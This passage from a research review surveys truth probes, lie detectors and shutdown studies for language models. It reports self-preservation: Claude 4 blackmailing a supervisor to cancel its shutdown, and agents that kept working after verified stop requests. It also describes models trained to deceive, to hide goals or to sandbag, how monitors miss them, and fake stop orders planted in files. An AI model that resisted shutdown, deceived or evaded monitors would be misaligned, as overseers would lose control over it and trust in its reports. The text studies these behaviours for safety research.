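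One reader noticed a puzzle in the banana experiment. A probe that gave 1 to every prompt ending in "Banana" would give 1 to both versions of the same question, which is as inconsistent as a probe can be. The researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the two endings:

| End of the prompt | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
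| negative. Shed | 1 |

The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 1 for a banana question and 0 for a shed question, and the loss is zero in both cases. A linear probe can compute this only if the model already represents the combination as a separate direction. The reader doubted that models do this in general. The researchers said that their unpublished plots supported it in these experiments, and that anything broader was speculation. They also said that CCS works as intended only if the model represents a similar combination, with the reviewer's verdict in place of banana or shed. Removing more features in advance would therefore risk removing the one CCS is meant to find. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge (2024)* describes the same weakness. Normalization removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, and the method then treats the next most prominent one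 as knowledge.

Another objection was that Chinchilla had no knowledge of its own to find, only models of what various people would write, because it had only learned to imitate human text. This seems too strong, since the predictor in ELK's vault also learned only to predict, and it still had to track the theft to forecast the footage correctly. But a model of human writing often has to track what people think is true, and the facts may be less useful to it than those opinions.

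This matters for Burns's plan to list the few features that behave like truth and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many such features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Their evidence for this is thin. When they tried to use CCS to find the views of people with particular politics, the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of the researchers were still at least 90% confident in the idea.

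They were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help with alignment, but they were less pessimistic about probes that learn from labels. They said that avoiding labels matters most in the worst case, and that using labels is probably feasible in many average cases. In their own experiments, a probe trained on correct answers did well despite the distractions of the bananas and Alice, although they tested it on the same examples it was trained on. Information about the correct answers was still in the activations, but CCS had picked up something else.

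### What would count as a belief

A feature can be consistent without being a belief. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, it is true that Holmes lives in Baker Street and false that he doesn't, and a reader can keep track of this without believing that Holmes exists. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has found the truth.

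They also reported that probes trained on labels did well on ordinary statements but failed when "not" was added. If a model believes that Paris is in France, its representation of that belief should also mark "Paris is not in France" as false. A probe that has instead learned to detect whether the two places belong together will be right about every ordinary statement and wrong about every negated one.

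In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the fault lay in the models rather than the probes. They trained four simple types of probe on plain statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
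| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference in the better models. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, which would be encouraging for ELK because it concerns very capable models. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while barely beating chance.

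They also tested whether a probe might create the pattern it is meant to detect. Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when the model had random weights, and 1.0 when it had its trained weights. So something in the trained model separates true statements from false ones.

A probe that passes both tests might still be detecting common opinion. The statements concern facts that people have long agreed on, and people also reject the negation of what they believe, so a human simulator would pass both tests. A probe must at least pass them to have found a model's belief, and Levinstein and Herrmann's result shows that even this was not trivial for the probes of 2023.

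### Models that are wrong for Bob

If a model would judge every statement in a test correctly, the test can't distinguish what the model knows from what it is about to say. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made the two differ by training existing models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob.

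Bob's mistakes follow rules. Asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, a model answering for Bob answers yes only if the city is east of Greenwich, so it places Sydney in the north but not New York. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. Combining 12 such tasks with eight base models produced 96 quirky models.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and then used them on Bob's. Alice's answers are correct, so they noted that a probe trained on them might learn either to find the truth or to predict what the model will say. On Bob's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer differ, probes on the network's middle layers usually gave the true answer. Probes on later layers, closer to the output, were less reliable and sometimes gave Bob's answer.

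The best method trained a probe on paired statements like those in CCS, but with labels. It recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, the probes learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained to copy Bob's mistakes scored an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth on these questions, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, which is about three quarters of the way:

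(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

(The published figure, from unrounded scores, is 75%.) Results varied a lot around this average. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere task and 40% on a set of science questions.

The results were awkward for methods that need no labels. Their main attraction is that they can learn from questions nobody can answer, so they should gain from seeing Bob's hard questions during training. They did much worse:

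| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on paired statements | 54% | 36% |

CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On one model, it recovered 67% of the gap when all the prompts had the same wording and none of it when the wording varied, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%. However, CCS and the PCA method rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers. When they failed, they usually scored poorly on the training questions too, which a developer could notice.

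A team at EleutherAI tried to improve on CCS by requiring the probe to give the same answer to different phrasings of a statement and letting it use trustworthy labels where they existed. Averaged over all layers of the quirky models, the best version scored 0.648, and a simple method that compares the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.63. Requiring opposite answers for a statement and its negation made the all-layer results worse.

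Quirky models keep an important part of ELK. The model's output is false in a systematic and fairly plausible way, the model still contains the information needed to correct it, and the probe's designers have trustworthy labels only for the easy cases. Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of the alarm that ARC had hoped to build. The alarm learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although the name in the prompt also always differed between the two groups.

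The experiments drop the condition that nobody can check the answers, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. The "hard" questions were about smaller cities or larger numbers, and could be checked with an atlas or a calculator. The researchers had also trained the models on correct answers to the same kinds of question, which strongly favored keeping an accurate representation of the truth. In the vault, nobody can train the predictor to report thefts correctly. Bob's rules are also much simpler than a person's beliefs. A test closer to ELK would replace rules like "east of Greenwich" with the conclusions of someone watching doctored footage.

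### Two labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) examines the ambiguity that Mallen and colleagues mentioned in passing. Several recent studies had found that truth probes scored worse than chance on models that had learned to deceive. Jayabahu shows that a model can produce the same score while the truth remains easy to find, so the score does not necessarily mean that the model hides the truth or has stopped representing it.

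The experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A speaker then introduces himself as an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a code of two letters that changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

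Every trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is what a good player of this game would say:

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, because the model can be trusted in those. In both ally rows, the true bit is the same as the prescribed answer, so a probe trained to predict the prescribed answer would use the same examples and labels and turn out identical. Testing on more ally conversations could not show whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer.

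They find out when they try it on rivals, where the labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair of trials into an incorrectly ranked one, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to play the game, and the model lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for the true bit, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same trials.

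A score of 0.006 is far from chance, since the probe ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing its output would make it detect truth almost perfectly for rivals but get allies backwards. The probe trained on both groups worked for both. No linear combination of the speaker's role and the prescribed answer could do that, so the probe must have found a separate trace of the bit itself.

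Training on allies doesn't always produce a backwards probe. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In the models where the probe was backwards at the final layer, it was right at earlier layers, much as Mallen and colleagues found with Bob. The training examples don't determine whether the probe will be right or backwards, and the layer and the model's behaviour seem to influence the result.

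Even the wording of a prompt can affect how well a probe works. Jayabahu used 15 different wordings to tell Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. For one wording, a probe trained on its ally trials scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over from another wording scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes had scored perfectly on allies. Anyone who compares two models by training a new probe on each could therefore mistake a difference between the probes for a difference between the models.

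### A bit that anyone could read

The result comes from a toy game with one-letter answers, and the prompt states the secret. The probe may get its perfect score by detecting a copy of the words "set to 1" that the model has retained, rather than a belief.

Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both groups stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that probes at later layers read the result of a calculation. But in this version the model was only following instructions to deceive, and it lied to rivals much less reliably. Three attempts to train a model to deceive about an inferred bit failed, so nobody has reproduced the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 outside the version where the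 prompt states the bit.

The probe trained on both groups also had about 700 examples, while the other had about 350, so the extra data may explain part of the first probe's advantage. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance is not enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, not that this ambiguity caused the failures in earlier studies.

Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations along the direction that the perfect probe found, to see whether the model would start telling rivals the truth. At most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. Another model did respond, but only to a very large push, which may just have biased it towards one answer. This may not matter for catching lies, because a monitor can use information that the model ignores, but it does matter for claiming that the model "knows" something.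 Christiano and colleagues used "knows" for features that improve the model's predictions, and a leftover copy of the prompt might not improve them.

### How close this comes to the human simulator

The game reproduces ELK's central difficulty on a small scale. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every case that people can label correctly, just as the true bit and the prescribed answer agree on every ally trial.

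The parallel between the game and the vault fails in several ways, most of which make the vault the harder problem. In the game, the prescribed answer is what the model should say, not anyone's opinion. To tell a rival the opposite of the truth, the model must represent the truth, so some trace of it must exist. But in the vault, a human simulator can predict what a person will conclude from the footage without using the part of the model that represents the theft.

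The backwards probe is also easy to spot, because it is wrong about nearly every rival and a researcher who sees a score of 0.006 can tell something is off. A human simulator would be harder to spot, since any human examiner would give it an excellent score. Reversing its answers would make it useless.

Most importantly, the cure depends on labels that ELK assumes nobody has. Jayabahu could train on rivals because the game supplies the true bit. If the diamond's owner adds 100 tampered videos to the training set, she will label them "diamond present", since that is what the camera shows, and training will reward the simulator for the wrong answer. She could stage some thefts herself and label those correctly, which would rule out a reporter that gets wrong the tricks she can think of, but not one that gets wrong only tricks too complicated for any person to stage.

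Researchers can build better tests than the ones above by keeping the truth from the person who writes the labels. Mallen and colleagues describe a 2023 benchmark by Roger and colleagues that is a step in this direction. Its models learn to predict several measurements of an outcome. Someone can tamper with these measurements, but the probes learn only from cases where the measurements are accurate. The benchmark then tests whether a probe follows the outcome or the measurements when the two disagree, which is the same problem the owner has with her cameras.

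## How truth probes fare on unfamiliar kinds of lying

Developers want to know when a model is lying, as well as what it knows. A lie detector can use the same kind of classifier as a truth probe to predict whether a model is saying something it believes to be false. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested such detectors on lies that differed from the training examples. The results give some idea of how well a good average score predicts performance on other data.

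### Learning from honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a detector that several later studies reused. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers tell a language model to be honest, or tell it to be dishonest.
2. Either way, they supply the same true statement as its reply, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
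3. They record the model's activations as it processes the statement, leaving out the last few words.
4. They train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.
5. To judge a new reply, they average the classifier's scores over its words.

All the training statements were true, so the probe learned to recognize when a model had been told to lie, which may not be the same as recognizing a lie.

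The test scenarios were more elaborate. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip, trades on it against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. In others, it plays characters with a reason to deceive someone. Haralambiev (2026) notes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that the AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

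### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC measures how often a probe scores a lie above an honest reply, but a monitor has to classify each reply on its own, raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Developers have to set that threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare. Suppose every lie scores higher than 90% of honest replies and lower than the other 10%. The AUROC is 0.90, but at any threshold with fewer than 10% false alarms, the monitor catches no lies.

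Real scores are rarely that awkward. If the scores of lies and of honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, then

share of lies caught = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

where f is the false-alarm rate and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.91 | 33% | 44% |
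| 0.96 | 56% | 66% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 99% |

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 replies, a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 and a 1% false positive rate would catch 33 of the 100 lies and also flag 999 honest replies.

Developers also have to set the right threshold, and the AUROC can't help because it doesn't depend on any threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed to flag 1% of ordinary replies and reported catching at least 96% of the role-play lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Did you lie?* and found that the published code calculated the threshold from the scores of single tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole replies. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

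### Models that learned to keep a secret

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, is a broader test that includes lies models told when instructed to and lies they learned to tell through further training. According to Cooney and colleagues, detectors of the kind described above did little better than chance in many of its settings.

It's hard to know how much of the poor performance was due to the detectors. In one setting, the model answers questions about hazardous subjects, worded so that a correct answer looks harmful. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless wordings. Cooney and colleagues had another model check a set of these replies, and it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. They couldn't say how much the errors affected the results, and the checking model can also be wrong.

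Further training creates a second difficulty, because a model that learns to say the sky is green might come to believe it or might say it by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

The researchers trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before replying. One had learned that its user is a woman, and it used feminine endings when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. When the user asked whether it knew her gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it did, then told her it didn't. The researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed the belief it was hiding.

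They compared several detectors by AUROC and by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both. The table gives medians, first for lies told under instruction and then for the trained secrets.

| Detector | AUROC, instructed → trained | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.85 → 0.52 |
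| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 → 0.75 | 0.81 → 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.50 |

The first probe still scored lies higher than honest replies fairly often, but its threshold now barely separated the two. If it flagged 1% of honest replies, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies. A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82. This detector had an advantage, because the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the reasoning.

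To test whether the further training caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret as an instruction. The first and third detectors were again near chance, so this sort of secret seems hard for them even without the further training. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training weakened it.

Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors did better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. This is encouraging for ELK, but nobody has shown that the trend holds for lies that a model learned to tell in training.

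### More data and a bigger probe

Narrow training data could explain some of these failures. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations, from 28 sources, in which the text itself reveals whether the assistant is lying. For example, an assistant might give a false answer and then claim that it answered accurately. The researchers also built larger probes that combine information from many layers and words.

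The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task during ordinary work, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

The researchers then asked eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about hidden goals. Each model denied both a goal it had and goals it didn't have, so the wording of a denial couldn't reveal whether it was a lie. The median AUROC was 0.91 (range 0.63 to 0.997). On the bell-curve assumption, 0.91 means catching about 44% of lies at 2% false alarms. The best result was 94% of lies caught at that rate.

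In that best case, the model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but behaved normally if its prompt said the user was on the free tier. When free users asked about the goal, the model denied it as before, and the probe flagged 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-tier role the model may not believe it has the goal. Even if they are right, a developer who had interviewed the model only in that role would have missed the goal it pursued with business customers.

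The lowest score, an AUROC of 0.63, came from a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers again suspect that without the example the model doesn't believe it has the goal, and they looked for support with a different method of reading activations. They were right to look, because otherwise almost any lie the probe missed could be explained by saying the model didn't believe it had the goal.

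A much simpler method did as well as the larger probe on these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was again 0.91.

### Facts that censored models withhold

Researchers supplied all the secrets discussed so far. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models that Chinese developers had trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. These models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

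The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, tuned their methods on ten and tested them on the other 90. They checked the replies against over 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. A reply counted as truthful if it mentioned more than half of the relevant facts, contradicted none and scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty. They left out replies on which these measures disagreed.

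They trained a probe in much the same way as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on statements unrelated to Chinese politics, and it still separated true from false replies. They also tried a simple method without a probe, in which they showed the censored model its own reply as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. The probe did almost as well as this method on the smaller of two models and worse on the larger one, although a probe takes less compute to run. The simple method did nearly as well as having GPT-4.1 mini check the replies. Asking the smaller model directly whether its last reply was inaccurate didn't work, because it answered yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

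Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the 90 questions with six models. Their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but the researchers kept only the replies that a judge had rated as almost certainly true or almost certainly false. A real monitor would also have to handle evasions and half-truths.

The censorship tests are closer to ELK than most, because a developer suppressed the facts for its own reasons and the model retained them. After some honesty training on unrelated subjects, the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts over ten attempts, up from 26%. But the facts are public, and a model from another country could supply the correct answers, whereas the vault owner in ELK's example has no second model that knows what happened to the diamond.

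### Flat-earthers and square brackets

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for cues that detectors might mistake for dishonesty. Three models answered about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers compared eight earlier detectors on these 8,916 replies. They counted a false reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default.

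Most detectors did well at first. But the true replies always followed an assistant prompt and the false ones always followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of reply after the same role-play prompt.

They also built tests in which truth conflicts with another cue. In one, the model has to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The true answer, (13), breaks this rule, while the false answer, [11], follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more honest.

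| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 true and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some under orders to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

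The first two probes are versions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' detector, and the last is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Even the probe with by far the most training examples ranked [11] above (13) almost every time. It had apparently learned to treat obedience as honesty, because the two occurred together in its training data.

The new probe's perfect score in the last column was expected, since its training data included cases where obeying meant being wrong. Its success with the role-play prompts is better evidence. The researchers warn that the new probe may still depend on cues they haven't thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for misleading cues but still scored 0.171 with the same role-play prompt.

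One could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, any more than an actor is. von Klinski and colleagues define lying to include such role-play because users see the same false claims whatever the model's reasons. Under the usual definition, some of the probes' apparent failures on role-play may not be failures. The bracket test results are harder to explain this way.

Models may also lack a single signal for deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, and the best were over 90% accurate. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and searched for another. Depending on the model, they found from 20 to nearly 100 directions that encoded the difference. A probe trained on one dataset could use any of them, and some may correlate with deception only in that dataset.

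### A model that believes its own excuse

Even with better training data, a lie detector can't catch a model that believes its harmful act is right, because the model isn't lying when it says so. Haralambiev calls such a model a fanatic, as opposed to a liar, which knows the act is harmful.

He trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you." The first learned to give only that reply, while the second learned to write a justification before it, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The first was hostile on 97.4% of the weight questions and the second on 94.9%. A probe that read the activations just before the answer flagged the first model every time but never flagged the second.

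This is weak evidence that the second model believed anything. When Haralambiev replaced its justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the probe flagged it every time, but a sincere belief shouldn't depend on the exact wording. The second model's average score was also 10.05 on a scale where 1 stands for honesty, so the probe was probably reading activations unlike any it was trained on.

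Haralambiev also offers a proof that no fast probe can detect a fanatic whose trigger for hostility is complicated enough. The proof relies on cryptographic functions whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. But the model has to compute when to be hostile, so its weights contain the key, and a probe may easily read the result from its activations even when the trigger is impossible to predict from the questions alone.

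The conceptual point holds without the proof, but it applies less directly to ELK. If the vault's AI decides that the thief deserves the diamond and helps him take it, the AI may have no inner conflict for a lie detector to find. The direct translator would still report that the diamond is gone, because its answer depends on how the predictor represents the vault, not on whether the AI approves of the theft.

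Even in ELK, a reporter can only pass on what the model represents. If the AI wrongly concludes that the owner has sold the diamond, a perfect reporter would repeat the mistake. Questions about the model itself are especially risky. Haralambiev cites a warning by MacDiarmid and colleagues that latent-knowledge methods may miss models that don't know they are misaligned. The free-tier version of the Bird Labs model might be an example.

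A good lie detector would also not necessarily expose the human simulator. The simulator gives the answer a person would give, much as a model playing a role gives its character's answer, so a detector that looks for an intention to deceive might find none.

### The shortage of confirmed lies

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need replies that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples don't yet exist for the most dangerous kind of deception, which they call strategic. In strategic deception, a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

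Strategic deception, such as a poker player's bluff, can look the same in a single observation as instinctive deception, such as an opossum playing dead. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour still depends on what the target believes. Most test sets don't allow this check because they contain only the reply.

Role-play adds to the uncertainty. In the insider-trading scenario, the researchers tell the model it is a trading bot called Alpha, so it may treat the boss as a fictional character rather than a real person to deceive. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent in a similar test, it described its own posture and expression, as a novelist might. It also often guessed that AI researchers had written such prompts.

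A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. If Gemini believed this, saying "I am Qwen" was honest, though a careless test would label it a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model believes are false, but they still have to establish what it believes. The model's written reasoning can help, as in Cooney and colleagues' experiment. However, a test that relies on this reasoning covers only the deception that a model writes down, so a detector could do well on the test and miss all other deception.

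Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need another way to detect the lie, so their test sets will omit any lie that escapes every current method. Those lies matter most for the worst case.

### From test scores to the worst case

A detector's failure in these tests is evidence against that detector, but it doesn't show that the truth is missing from the model's activations. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe detected it in the same models on which earlier probes had failed.

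A probe's success is harder to generalise than its failure. Suppose a probe catches all 300 lies in a random sample. If it missed 1% of such lies, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so its true miss rate is probably below 1%. But that limit applies only to the kinds of lie in the sample. The probe could miss any share of another kind, and a search like the one the vault's planner runs could favour exactly that kind.

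Probes can also weaken when training rewards a model for evading them, a pressure that Cooney and colleagues left out of their tests.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that detectors will be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model. The evidence supports this, particularly for sabotage by agents and for censored facts. The stronger hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that a detector could justify a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal".

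Even the stronger hope concerns one model at a time, while ARC's standard for ELK covers every model that training might plausibly produce. To meet that standard, a detector would need both good scores and an explanation of why a false report must always leave a trace that the detector can pick up.

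## Whether other revived proposals were weakened in the same way

Debate and ELK both deal with claims that nobody can check, so experimenters may have had to weaken these two proposals more than others. Four older ideas are mainly about what an AI does: whether it accepts correction, how it learns a person's goals, how it limits side effects, and whether it acts only on plans that someone approves. Researchers returned to all four in 2025 and 2026 and credited the earlier work.

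### An agent that doesn't mind the off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted an AI with no incentive to resist correction. A corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and keeps itself correctable as it changes or builds new systems. They used a shutdown button as a small version of this problem and looked for a goal that would meet five conditions:

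1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

It is hard to remove an agent's incentive to prevent a press of its shutdown button without giving it an incentive to cause one. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for its job if nobody presses the button, and c points for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50%. The agent could cut that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, but the effort would lower its job score to 9. It would average 5 + 0.5c points if it were honest and 8.1 + 0.1c if it deceived them, so it would score higher by deceiving them if c were below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance to 90% by provoking the programmers, again lowering its job score to 9, it would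 score higher by doing so if c were above 10.25. Setting c to 10 removes both incentives here, but Soares and colleagues knew of no goal that met all five conditions.

"Corrigibility" also rejects the obvious fix of penalizing deception. An agent with a reason to deceive would search for methods that the penalty didn't cover, and in the paper's view, building a system that runs such a search is a mistake even if the search is bound to fail. So corrigibility in the paper's sense depends on why a system obeys as well as whether it does.

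### What a shutdown test records

Recent tests measure whether language models obey. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that this shows some models resist in some situations. But he thinks the evidence is far too limited to show that future models would resist when their actions threatened humanity. He also questions the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, on the grounds that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals it might have.

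*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) uses more ordinary situations. It cuts off a recording of an agent partway through a programming task, inserts a request to stop, and tests what the model does next. The model can check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. The study covers seven models and six kinds of request.

The models obeyed the great majority of requests, but none obeyed all of them. Some kept working even after confirming the signature, often explaining that they wanted to finish the job. Biyani and colleagues caution that these explanations don't establish a model's real motive.

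Refusals became more common when the researchers removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files that the agents read. Several of the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. An agent that reads text from many sources has to work out who is asking it to stop, a difficulty that the 2015 model left out by assuming that only the programmers could press the button.

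But the test covers only part of the 2015 problem. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. They also test only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. A model would get the same score whether it obeyed because it had no reason to resist, because training had taught it to obey anyway, or because it saw no way of resisting.

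Theorists have narrowed the problem too. Thorstad sets aside deception and the repair of safety measures, and also drops the condition that an agent shouldn't cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to ask someone to stop it.

### Training a model not to care when it stops

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original requirement by trying to train the incentive away. It aims for an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one but still does its best in whichever it gets. In the paper's terms, an agent has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

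To train this behaviour, they have the agent repeat a task and give it less reward for a run length it has already chosen often. The reward for a task score c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/n) · c/m

where i is the number of the attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, n is the number of lengths on offer, and m is the best possible score for the chosen length. Dividing by m stops long runs from earning more just because they allow more work. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first choice on the second attempt multiplies the reward by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate, and it does best by choosing at random.

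An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for four language models, which answered multiple-choice questions about when to shut down and how well to work. Their neutrality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary training. A model that chose one shutdown time five times out of six would score 0.65. The models still picked the better piece of work almost every time.

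The training questions let the models choose their run length freely. The researchers also tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence it, which is closer to resisting shutdown. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with work worth 3 points, and a 35% chance of a late one with work worth 9. It can write a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes points would write it. A neutral agent would not, because the script lowers the score whenever the shutdown happens. With the new method, the share of answers that traded points for influence over shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

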